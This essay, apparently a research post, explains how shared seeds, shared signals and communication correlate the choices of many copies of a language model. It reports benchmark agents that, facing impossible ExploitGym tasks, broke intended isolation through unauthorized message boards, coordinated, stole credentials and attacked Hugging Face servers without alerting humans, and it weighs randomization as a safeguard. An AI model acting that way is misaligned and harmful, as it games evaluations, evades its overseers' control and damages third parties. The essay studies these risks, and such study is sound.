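Suppose a second copy has a slightly different prompt, which changes the probabilities of "cat", "ball" and "car" from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With the same three random numbers, the finishing times are 1.72, 1.12 and 6.93, so this copy also writes "ball". If a third copy has probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, its times are 1.50, 1.86 and 8.66, so it writes "cat".

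Mathematicians call this *coupling*. Each copy still follows its own probabilities, so nobody who looked at one copy alone could tell that it was sharing its noise, but the two results are no longer independent. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, worked out exactly how often it makes two parties agree when they can't communicate. If the copies have next-token distributions *p* and *q*, the probability that both emit token *i* is

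$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i},\ \frac{q_j}{q_i}\right)}$$

provided that both copies give token *i* some chance. To be the choice of both copies, token *i* has to beat every rival in both races. A rival *j* has a relative strength of *p_j*/*p_i* in one race and *q_j*/*q_i* in the other, and beating it at the larger of these two strengths means beating it at both. So the two races amount to a single race in which token *i* has a strength of 1 and each rival has its larger strength. The chance of winning it is 1 divided by the sum.

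Suppose there are only two tokens, with *p* = (0.6, 0.4) and *q* = (0.5, 0.5). For the first token, the sum is 1 + max(0.4/0.6, 0.5/0.5) = 2, so both copies emit it 50% of the time. For the second, the sum is max(0.6/0.4, 0.5/0.5) + 1 = 2.5, so both emit it 40% of the time. The copies therefore agree 90% of the time. With private draws, they would agree only 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the time.

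In the remaining 10% of cases, the first copy emits the first token and the second copy emits the second token. The reverse never happens, because the first copy gives the first token a higher probability, so any noise that makes the second copy emit that token makes the first copy emit it too.

The total variation distance between these two distributions, TV for short, is 0.1. It's half the sum of the differences between the copies' probabilities. No method can make the copies agree more often than 1 − TV, since both can't emit a token more often than the less inclined copy emits it on its own. With two possible tokens, Gumbel-max sampling always reaches this ceiling. With more tokens it may fall short, but Daliri and colleagues prove that the agreement is always at least

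$$\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{1+\mathrm{TV}}$$

which is 82% when TV is 0.1. Bavarian and colleagues had shown in 2020 that no method without communication can guarantee more than this. Three copies are enough to see why. Suppose one chooses evenly between tokens A and B, another between A and C, and another between B and C. Each pair has a TV of 0.5. No token is open to all three, so on any draw at most one of the three pairs can match. At least one pair must therefore match no more than a third of the time, and (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) is exactly one third.

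The end-to-end sampler doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose one copy gives four tokens probabilities of 10%, 30%, 30% and 30%, while the other never uses the first token and gives the rest a third each. TV is again 0.1. The copies agree 90% of the time with Gumbel-max sampling, but only 80% of the time with the end-to-end sampler, because removing the first token moves the boundaries between all the others.

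With real models, the rate of agreement tends to be closer to the highest possible than to the guaranteed minimum. Daliri and colleagues compared Google's Gemma models with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters over 32 tokens of each answer, drawing 20,000 times at each position. With shared Gumbel noise, the two models' rate of agreement was often close to the highest possible.

Sharing random numbers raises the chance that two copies make the same choice by the largest factor when that choice is rare. The instance in the earlier example, which prefers asking permission by 5 logits, goes ahead without asking about once in 150 times. If two copies with this preference draw separately, both go ahead about once in 22,000 times. If they use the same random draw for this choice, both go ahead about once in 150 times. Each copy is as likely to misbehave as before, but the two now do it together,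 which is worse for acts that work only when several copies attempt them at once.

### Temperature with shared noise

Raising the temperature makes copies less alike when they draw separately, but it can make them more alike when they share noise. The table shows how often two copies agree when both prefer the same one of two tokens, but by different amounts.

| Logit gaps of the two copies | Private draws, T = 1 | Private draws, T = 2 | Shared noise, T = 1 | Shared noise, T = 2 |
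|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 56% | 52% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 and 5 | 98% | 82% | 99% | 96% |

In the top row, the higher temperature brings both copies closer to an even split. Their probabilities become more similar, so shared noise makes them agree more. In the bottom row, both copies were almost certain, and the higher temperature increases the small difference between their probabilities, so they agree less. Many tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain, so a higher temperature probably still reduces agreement over a whole answer. But if the copies share a seed, it doesn't reliably make them diverge at an individual choice.

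### How agreement fades with length

Even a small difference between prompts adds up. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, a preprint on training agents, extend the bound to whole passages. As long as two copies have written the same thing so far, each new token matches with a probability of at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV). If TV never exceeds *ε* over *L* tokens, the chance that all of them match is therefore at least

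$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^L$$

If the difference is exactly *ε* at every token, the chance that the copies write *L* identical tokens is also at most (1 − *ε*)^*L*. So if two contexts make the distributions differ by 1% at every token, the copies write 100 identical tokens between 13.5% and 37% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance is below 0.01%.

| TV at every token | 10 tokens match | 100 tokens match | 1,000 tokens match |
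|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% to 99% | 82% to 90% | 13.5% to 37% |
| 1% | 82% to 90% | 13.5% to 37% | Below 0.01% |
| 10% | 13% to 35% | Below 0.01% | Practically never |

This is still far more agreement than private draws produce. The DeepSWE runs at temperature 1.0 had about a one-in-a-million chance of matching for 100 tokens, even though their contexts were identical.

In real text the differences probably cluster at the forking tokens, but this changes the result only slightly. If 95 of 100 tokens have no difference and the other five each have a TV of 20%, the average is still 1%, and the chance of a perfect match is between 13% and 33%.

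### After the first mismatch

Once two copies emit different tokens, their contexts differ more than they did at the start, but the shared random numbers can still keep their outputs similar. If one copy writes "big" where the other writes "large", and each word is one token, the next random number still applies to the same place in both sentences. The copies may then choose the same tokens for a long stretch.

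If one copy's wording is a token longer, its random draws no longer line up with the other copy's, and the shared seed mostly stops linking their choices. The copies could later return to the same sentence and still, in effect, sample it independently, because each word in it gets different random numbers in each copy.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the noise stays aligned. The researchers had Llama 3 8B write a short fantasy story about a ship's captain called Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence, and had the model write the rest again. They saved the state of the random number generator at every token and restored it at the same position in the new version. Reusing the seed would not have been enough, because the model now started partway through the text and would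 have applied the first draws to the wrong tokens.

With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original within a few words. With the original noise, it repeated the next sentence exactly, about a captain who had sailed the seven seas in search of the Golden Isle. The two stories then diverged, starting with a small difference in how the captain sees the island. Lyra finds treasure that vanishes and realizes she has lost her crew and family, while Maeve wishes for her lost love, who walks out of the mist alive. Changing the name from Lyra to Maeve turned a sad ending into a happy one, even though the name had no obvious bearing on the plot and every random draw was held fixed.

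To test more than one story, Chatzi and colleagues also took 2,000 questions from a log of chatbot conversations and changed a single random token in each answer. They did this twice per answer, once in each half. With both 8-billion-parameter models they tested, continuations that reused the original noise stayed closer to the original wording, on average, than continuations with new noise.

For agents, the more important question is whether shared noise leads to the same result. Surio and colleagues provide some evidence from a study with a different aim. They were training small agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and wanted to know whether a particular decision, such as a search query, had helped. The usual way to check is to rerun from that decision with an alternative and compare the results. But the second run then draws different noise at every later step, so a different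 result may not be due to the decision. The researchers therefore gave the second run the same noise as the first from that point on, and called it a twin.

The researchers compared several ways of matching the noise between two runs. A correlation of 0 means the shared noise did not link the runs' outcomes, and 1 would mean it linked them completely.

| How the second run gets its noise | Correlation between outcomes |
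|---|---|
| Matched by the last four tokens written | 0.61 |
| Matched by turn, line and position in the line | 0.57 |
| Matched by turn and position in the turn | 0.49 |
| One seed for the whole run, used in order | 0.29 |
| Separate noise | 0.02 |

An ordinary shared seed, in the fourth row, gave about half the correlation of the carefully aligned noise. The agents' turns varied in length, and the draws no longer lined up after the first difference. In the top row, the noise depends only on the last four tokens, so two runs share it again as soon as those tokens match. Text watermarks often use a key of this kind. When a phrase recurs within one run, however, it gets the same noise again, which distorts the model's sampling probabilities.

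The correlation was strongest for decisions that hardly mattered. It was 0.72 for decisions that changed the chance of success by less than 5 percentage points, and 0.21 for those that changed it by more than 40. The tools also raised the correlation, because the same query always returned the same pages. When the researchers replaced each page with a different one 30% of the time, the average correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.36. These results come from one preprint, and mostly from an agent with 3 billion parameters that could search at most four times per question. Copies of an agent that works for hours would have many more chances to fall out of alignment with each other.

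### Exam answers that lean the same way

A shared seed should have the most effect on short answers, because the copies' random draws have no time to get out of step. Ali tested this in a July 2026 workshop paper, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. Qwen2.5-7B answered the same 500 multiple-choice questions 100 times at a temperature of 1. The questions came from MMLU, a set that covers dozens of subjects, and each answer was a letter from A to D or a few words at most.

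Normally, every answer in Ali's experiments had its own seed. In one run, however, all the questions in a single pass through the exam shared a seed, and the next pass used a different one. The prompts shared only their format, but the model usually gave its letter at the same step of each answer, so the same noise applied to each choice. If the noise at that step favoured B, it favoured B for both history and chemistry questions.

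Ali then measured how much the shares of A, B, C and D answers varied from one pass to the next. To find out how much variation chance alone would produce, Ali shuffled each question's answers among the passes, which breaks any connection between questions. The variance was 11.8 times the shuffled value with shared seeds but only 1.03 times with separate seeds, so separate seeds left practically no connection between questions.

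The number of correct answers per pass looked normal. When the noise made B more likely, the model gained on questions where B was right and lost about as much on the others. Someone who checked only these totals would have concluded that the answers were independent. Ali found the connection only by looking at which questions the model got right on the same pass.

The seed also had little effect on most questions. Only 41 of the 500 were borderline, meaning the model answered them correctly in between 5% and 95% of the passes. It got the rest right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, regardless of the random draws. This was a single run with one fairly small model, but the result matches the formula for coupling, which predicts that shared noise decides the close calls, all in the same direction, and has little influence where the model already has a strong preference.

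### Comparing models with the same luck

Corvelo Benz and colleagues use shared seeds to compare models. Suppose one model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. If they use separate random numbers, the better model is right and the other wrong in 30% of trials, and the reverse happens in 20%. If they share random numbers and have only two possible answers, the better model is right and the other wrong in 10% of trials, and the reverse never happens. The average difference is 10 percentage points in both cases, but sharing reduces the variance of the difference from 0.49 to 0.09, so measuring it equally well takes fewer than a fifth as many trials.

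The reduction in samples was smaller with real models but still large. The researchers gave MMLU questions to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and to three *quantized* versions of the 8-billion model, which were compressed by storing the weights with fewer bits. Sharing the noise let them compare the 1-billion and 3-billion models on college computer science with 40% fewer samples for the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar pairs, but sharing the noise made essentially no difference for very different models.

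The effect was weaker for longer answers. The six models each wrote short replies to 500 requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and GPT-4o judged which of two replies was better or declared a tie. When the 8-billion-parameter model and its most lightly compressed version used the same random numbers, the number of ties rose by 24%. This changed the ranking from a tie for first place between the two models, when they used separate random numbers, to first place for the uncompressed one alone.

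A lightly compressed model is a good stand-in for a copy with a slightly different context, since both have nearly the same probabilities as the original. So shared seeds make such copies more alike, even in open-ended writing. But when a judge compared the replies, shared seeds produced only about a quarter more ties, which is short of near-total agreement.

### Who can share a seed

Copies most easily end up sharing a seed by accident. vLLM, the serving program that Ali used, accepts a seed with each request and gives that request its own random number generator. Two requests with the same seed therefore get the same random numbers, no matter what else the server is doing. Developers often put a fixed seed in their code to make results repeatable. If that code sends the same seed with a thousand different requests, it recreates Ali's experiment. Ali recommends giving every sampled answer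 its own seed.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can control the seeds of all the copies they run. Customers of a hosted model control at most the seeds of their own requests, and only if the provider offers the setting. OpenAI added a seed setting to its API in 2023 and, as is usual, said it would try to make outputs repeatable but didn't guarantee it. The API also returned a code identifying the state of OpenAI's system, so customers could tell when a change on OpenAI's side might have altered the output.

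Rounding is one reason for such caution, but it disrupts coupling less than it disrupts exact repetition. A rounding error changes the probabilities only slightly, as a very small difference in context would. Two copies with the same seed would eventually diverge, but could still agree on most close decisions before then.

*Speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up a large model, can also change the text that a seed produces. A small, fast model, the drafter, proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. In the standard method, the large model accepts each proposed token with a certain probability and otherwise draws a replacement. This preserves the large model's probabilities, but the particular text depends on what the drafter proposed. Daliri and colleagues asked Gemma 27B whether certain hard computing problems can be approximated efficiently. With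 the standard method, it gave one answer alone, another with a 9-billion-parameter drafter and a third with a 2-billion-parameter one. A provider can therefore change what a seed produces by updating only the drafter.

Their alternative has the two models share Gumbel noise. The large model picks its token from its own probabilities and the noise, and the draft is useful only if it matches that token. With this method, all three set-ups produced the same answer. A provider that adopted it would make its seeds more dependable and, as a side effect, copies with the same seed would diverge less easily.

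Copies normally can't see the seed or the random numbers, because the decoder handles them outside the network. An instance can see which token was chosen, but that reveals very little about the random number behind it and nothing useful about the next one. It also can't tell whether another instance has the same seed. Two copies could therefore make the same unlikely choice because they share random numbers, but neither could plan on it. An agent that launches other agents might be able to set their seeds, if its tools allow it, but it still wouldn't see the random numbers.

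### Signals that every copy can read

Copies can also share randomness that they can see. Today's date, a news headline, a share price or a number on a web page may be unpredictable in advance but identical for every copy that reads it. Unlike a seed, this information enters the context as ordinary text, so it doesn't have to line up with particular token positions, it remains available throughout the run, and a copy can reason about it.

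Shared text can make copies' answers correlated even when no copy treats it as a signal. If the model responds to the text, the effect can be about as strong as that of a shared seed. In another part of the exam study, Ali gave every answer its own seed but put the same five sample questions and answers before each question in a pass, with a new random set for each pass. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the sample answers' letters, and the variance of its letter shares was 11.3 times the chance level, nearly as high as Qwen2.5-7B's with a shared seed. Qwen2.5-7B hardly copied the letters, and its variance was 1.8 times the chance level.

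In 1974, the economist Robert Aumann worked out what players can gain by deliberately responding to such signals. In a Nash equilibrium, players who randomize do so independently. In Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, each player first sees a signal, which may be related to the other players' signals, and follows a rule that assigns an action to each signal. The rule is an equilibrium if no player can gain by breaking it while the others follow it.

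Suppose two copies of an assistant each book a restaurant for a different person, and the two people want to have dinner together. The copies can't communicate, and each must choose between two restaurants, one near each person's home. If both copies pick the same restaurant, the person who lives near it gets a benefit worth 2 and the other gets 1. If they pick different ones, both people get nothing.

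If each copy randomizes separately, the balanced equilibrium is for each to pick its own user's favourite two thirds of the time. The copies then match in only 4 cases out of 9, and each user gets 0.67 on average. If both copies see the same coin toss, they can choose the first restaurant on heads and the second on tails. They then always match, and each user gets 1.5 on average. Neither copy has a reason to deviate, because going to the other restaurant alone is worth nothing.

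| | Chance of matching | Average benefit for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Private chance, balanced equilibrium | 44% | 0.67 |
| A coin that both copies can see | 100% | 1.5 |

A fixed rule, such as always picking the first restaurant, would make the two choices match just as often. The shared coin is fairer, since neither person has to travel every time. It also keeps anyone who can't see the coin from predicting the choice, while the copies can still predict each other. If each copy flipped its own coin, outsiders couldn't predict its choice, but neither could the other copy.

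Signals can achieve more when each player sees only part of the information. In a standard example, two drivers approach a crossing, and each can yield or go. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both go, they crash and get nothing. When the drivers randomize independently, the symmetric equilibrium has each yield two thirds of the time. They then crash one time in nine, and each gets 4.67 on average.

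Now suppose a mediator picks one of three plans at random, with equal chances: both drivers yield, only the first goes, or only the second goes. The mediator tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to go or to yield, so yielding is worth 4 on average and going only 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so going is better. Both therefore obey, they never crash, and each gets 5 on average. If the mediator told both drivers the whole plan, they would no longer reliably obey, because each would gain by going whenever the plan was for both to yield.

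A hidden seed can't serve as a signal in Aumann's sense, because players have to observe a signal before they can follow a rule about it. Players can observe public information, but they also need the same rule for using it. Copies of one model may well arrive at the same rule separately, as they did when the goal was to match on a number and they mostly chose 1, but this isn't guaranteed. If one of the booking assistants takes heads to mean the first restaurant and the other takes it to mean the second, they will never choose the same restaurant, which is worse than if they had ignored the coin and each chosen at random independently.

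## When instances can communicate: a debate experiment and the Hugging Face incident

The two booking assistants could both see a coin but could not communicate. When copies can read each other's output, one copy's choice becomes part of the next copy's context, and separate random draws may no longer keep their choices different.

### How many voters a group is worth

People who run several copies and take a vote hope that the copies will make different mistakes. The correlation between two copies' errors, written *ρ* (rho), measures how far this hope fails. If each copy is wrong with probability *e*, and both are wrong with probability *b*, then

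$$\rho = \frac{b-e^2}{e(1-e)}$$

The correlation *ρ* is 0 when the copies err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. If each copy is wrong 20% of the time, two independent copies would both be wrong 4% of the time. If both are wrong 8% of the time instead, *ρ* is (0.08 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.25.

Voting works by averaging out individual errors, and correlated errors average out more slowly. With *n* copies, correlation multiplies the variance of the share that get the answer right by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The group is therefore worth only this many independent voters:

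$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

When the correlation *ρ* between voters is 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

| Copies voting | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

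Suppose each copy is right 60% of the time. A majority of a thousand independent copies would almost never be wrong, but a majority of ten would be wrong about 27% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.1 would be wrong about as often as ten independent ones. This comparison is approximate because the formula matches the variance of the vote, not its whole distribution.

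Copies' errors can be correlated even if the copies don't communicate. The DeepSWE coding agents worked separately, but the intraclass correlation of their results, which plays the same role as *ρ* here, was at least 0.5. Any number of them would therefore count as at most two independent voters.

### Three copies debate for twelve rounds

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much communication adds to this correlation. Three agents debated each of 2,400 questions about facts and reasoning, moral judgments, and whether to comply with risky requests. The agents in each debate were copies of the same model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9.

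In the opening round, each copy answered alone. In every later round, it saw its own previous answer and those of the other two, including their reasoning, and answered again. A debate also gives the copies more time to think, which could change their answers even if they ignored each other. To control for this, the researchers ran the same number of rounds with each copy seeing only its own previous answer. The main debates had three more rounds after the opening answers, and a subset of 600 questions had twelve.

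| | Debate | Reflecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Effective voters after 3 rounds, all questions with a reference answer | 1.07 | 1.27 to 1.62 |
| Effective voters after 12 rounds, questions on which the copies first disagreed | 1.02 to 1.07 | 1.70 to 2.10 |
| Correlation implied by the row above | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Groups in full agreement after 12 rounds, having first disagreed | 94% to 99% | 35% to 37% |

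The ranges cover the three models. After the first round of debate, three copies were equivalent to between 1.51 and 1.87 independent ones. After twelve rounds, they were equivalent to barely more than one. The copies that reflected alone look more independent in the second row than in the first because the second row leaves out questions that all three found easy or all three got wrong in the same way.

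The debates improved accuracy only slightly. With Qwen and Gemma, a majority vote after three rounds of debate was right about 1.2 percentage points more often than a vote on the opening answers. With Llama, the gain was half a point, which could have been due to chance. But after debating, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often than when they reflected alone. This happened on 19.2% of questions instead of 11.8% with Llama, and on 9.8% instead of 6.6% with Qwen.

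Debate usually spread the answer that most copies already held. When two of the three copies agreed at the start and all three agreed at the end, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. When most of the Qwen or Llama copies started with the same wrong answer, all three ended with it 76% of the time after debating, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama when the copies reflected alone.

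The effect depended on how much the copies agreed beforehand. With Qwen, debate raised the rate of full agreement by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs, such as whether a school should group pupils by ability. It made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests, because the copies already agreed on those.

### What reading another copy's answer does

A message from another copy can change which option a model favours most, which raising the temperature can't do. Batra and colleagues measured how much messages from disagreeing copies changed the logit gap between the reader's earlier answer and the answer in the messages. The average shift towards the other answer was 1.95 logits with Qwen and 5.23 with Gemma.

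Suppose a copy's own answer leads the other answer by 1 logit, so the copy has a 27% chance of switching at *T* = 1. Doubling the temperature would raise that chance to 38%. A shift of 1.95 logits toward the other answer would raise it to 72%, and a shift of 5.23 logits would raise it to more than 98%.

The reasoning in the messages mattered more than the bare answers. With Qwen, a message containing only the final answer moved the gap by 0.59 logits, and one containing only the reasoning moved it by 1.31. The supposed author mattered too. When the researchers presented another copy's text, unchanged, as the receiving copy's own earlier opinion, the gap moved a further 0.75 to 1.30 logits towards that opinion, depending on the model.

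Many copies that changed their answer had in effect decided before they wrote anything. When researchers made these copies choose immediately after reading the messages, they picked the answer they would later write in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. For copies that reflected alone, the figure was only 13% to 35%. Random sampling normally has the most room to change a copy's answer while the copy is reasoning, but after a message from another copy, that reasoning often just supports a choice already made.

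The experiment used small models, groups of three and a single temperature. It can't show whether a higher temperature would slow the convergence, or how independent the copies in a larger group would stay if each read only some of the others' output.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents came into contact without OpenAI intending it, and hundreds of them attacked another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their text. OpenAI published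 its own report the same day, but they hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a test program through one specified flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks. The agents that looked for other ways to pass usually had one of these tasks.

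While looking, some of them noticed traces of other agents in a service that all the sandboxes used. On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message there asking whether any of the others had an idea. Other agents found the request and worked out how to reply. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Within three hours, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages.

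About 1,200 agents had used this message board by July 13. If the "tens of thousands" of agents launched means at least 20,000, that is at most about 6% of them. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the board, so Wijk and colleagues report little about the agents that never came across it.

The first contact was one of several times that agents found a way to communicate. Other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier, by a different route. OpenAI had also erased an older set of agents' messages on July 6, when it replaced the shared service, and the agents started communicating again about two days later. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which may have made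 them more willing to do so here.

Many of the agents' messages were strings of abbreviations with almost no context, but other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

The board also let the agents divide up work, which copies do badly when they can't communicate. Agents chose names, often based on their tasks, and assigned jobs to one another. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget introduced itself, took over the founder's notes and became a leading coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. Remaining budget helped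 determine who did what. Agents with little left took on experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest.

### From one agent to seven hundred

The agents wanted to know how the benchmark would score them, and some hoped to find clues on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The board's founder raised the idea on July 9. The table shows how the attack grew from there.

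| Time | What one agent did | What the others did |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, morning | Found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them | Some tried to get into private datasets |
| July 11, early morning | The same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server | The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% |
| July 11, afternoon | Another agent became able to run its own code on the servers | Agents took on specialized roles, and most of the board's traffic concerned the attack |

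About 700 agents took part in the attack. Some of the other 500 had probably finished before it began, since many early users of the board had small budgets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. Agents that found the board during the attack joined in almost immediately.

Many of the agents had the same reason to join, so they weren't only imitating each other. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

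| Reason the agent gave | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared tools or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of their analysis, also took part in the attack, and they found that it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. Still, the labels suggest that most agents would have wanted what they stood to gain from the attack even if nobody had asked them to join. The agents needed the board to learn that the attack was possible and how to carry it out.

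Some agents took part in the attack partly because others were doing so. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The copies in the debate experiment responded similarly to what the others wrote, although they were only choosing answers to questions.

Harmless habits also spread on the board. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently. By then, more agents had the problem that a mailbox solved, since the board's main list had become too long to read comfortably. Other agents took up the idea, and one copied a mailbox seven minutes after its owner had created it. By July 13, the board had 19,504 messages in mailboxes.

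### The agents that held back

Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. In one case Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent recognized that another had probably uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, called this malicious and refused to take part. Another agent had credentials that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to, because of the ethical risk, but kept using its stolen access.

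One objection did change another agent's behaviour. An agent that had gained access to someone's email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get access, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's servers.

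A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, others saw no way to report it, and some raised it on the message board instead.

The attack faded because agents stopped running or were locked out, and objections had little to do with it. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

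### How communication makes a rare act common

The incident suggests that when many copies of a model run with separate random draws, at least one is likely to find an option that any single copy would be very unlikely to find. If that copy can communicate the option to the others, it may then become common.

Suppose 30,000 copies each have one chance in 10,000 of finding a particular option. The chance that at least one finds it is

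$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000}\approx 0.95$$

On average, three copies find the option. Now suppose that all 30,000 had the same context and the same seed, and that rounding errors never separated them. They would all produce the same run, so there would be a one in 10,000 chance that every copy found the option, and otherwise none would. The average would still be three, but separate draws make it very likely that a few copies find the option.

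| | Chance that any copy finds the option | Copies that act on it, if any do |
|---|---|---|
| Same context and seed | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Separate draws, no communication | 95% | About 3 |
| Separate draws, with a board that 1,200 copies read and 58% act on | 95% | About 700 |

The last row uses the proportions from the incident, but the one-in-10,000 chance is invented, and the row assumes that any copy that finds the option posts it. Nobody can work out the real chance from the transcripts, because once one agent had posted a discovery, the others had no reason to look for it themselves. The number of separate discoveries is therefore weak evidence of how many agents would have made it alone.

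The discoveries weren't fully independent either. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials was looking for them because of a request on the board, and the result then spread through communication between agents.

It's also unclear how much of the variety among the agents came from sampling. OpenAI was running a benchmark and didn't vary the seeds to test their effect, and Wijk and colleagues don't report the sampling temperature. The agents had different tasks and budgets, and those in the attack came from at least two models. About 95% were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. A discovery could therefore have come from a lucky sample, a particular task or a longer run. There was no comparable group of agents without a message board, so the incident can't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face on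 their own.

Communication matters even more when an act takes several discoveries. Suppose an attack needs two separate discoveries, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making each one. A single copy makes both about once in 100 million runs, so the chance that any of 30,000 isolated copies does is about 0.03%. If the copies can share what they find, different copies can make the two discoveries. The chance that at least one copy makes a given discovery is about 95%, so the chance that the group ends up with both is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

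The attack on Hugging Face combined discoveries in this way. One agent found the credentials and the way to read files, and another became able to run code. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

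## Proposals to randomize instances as a safeguard

Even copies that can't communicate might all do the same harmful thing at the same time. One suggested remedy is to add randomness. *Ensuring Safety in Mixed Deployment* (2026), an essay on how to run many AI models when nobody knows which of them to trust, lists "noise injection" among the ways to keep them from misbehaving together. It gives the idea a single line and doesn't estimate how much it would help.

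### A thousand copies, each with its own draw

Suppose a harm happens only if many copies attempt it at once, and each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of attempting it. If the copies draw independently, the number that attempt it has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. A large group therefore almost never acts together, although at least one copy almost certainly acts, since the chance that none does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

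If a single draw decides for all 1,000 copies, there is a 99% chance that none of them acts and a 1% chance that all of them do, so the average number that act is still 10.

| Copies the harm needs | Chance of harm with private draws | Chance of harm with one shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 1% |
| 10 | 54% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 1% |

With these numbers, separate random draws lower the risk if the harm needs 19 or more copies, and raise it if fewer are enough. Most deployed copies already draw separately, so developers have this protection unless they send the same seed with every request.

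Randomization protects only against acts that copies must carry out at the same moment. If the same copies face the choice on 100 separate occasions, about 63% of them will act at least once. That could be enough to cause harms that build up over time, such as many copies each adding a small flaw to the same software.

### When circumstances move every copy at once

The calculation assumes that each copy's probability stays at 1% whatever happens. But circumstances can raise or lower it for all the copies together. Let *p* be the probability that a copy acts in a given situation, the same for every copy, and let *p* vary from one situation to the next. If *N* is the number of copies that act, out of *n*, its variance is

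$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = n\,E[p(1-p)] + n^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where *E* means the average over situations. The first term comes from the luck of the separate draws within each situation. The second comes from the situations themselves, because the expected number of copies that act is *np*, which moves whenever *p* does. Private seeds make the draws independent once the situation has fixed *p*, but they don't change *p*, so they leave the second term untouched. That term also grows with the square of *n*, so it dominates in large groups.

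Suppose *p* is 0.9 in 1% of situations and 0.001 in the rest. On average, *p* is still about 1% and about 10 copies still act. But in most situations about one copy acts, and in the other 1% about 900 do.

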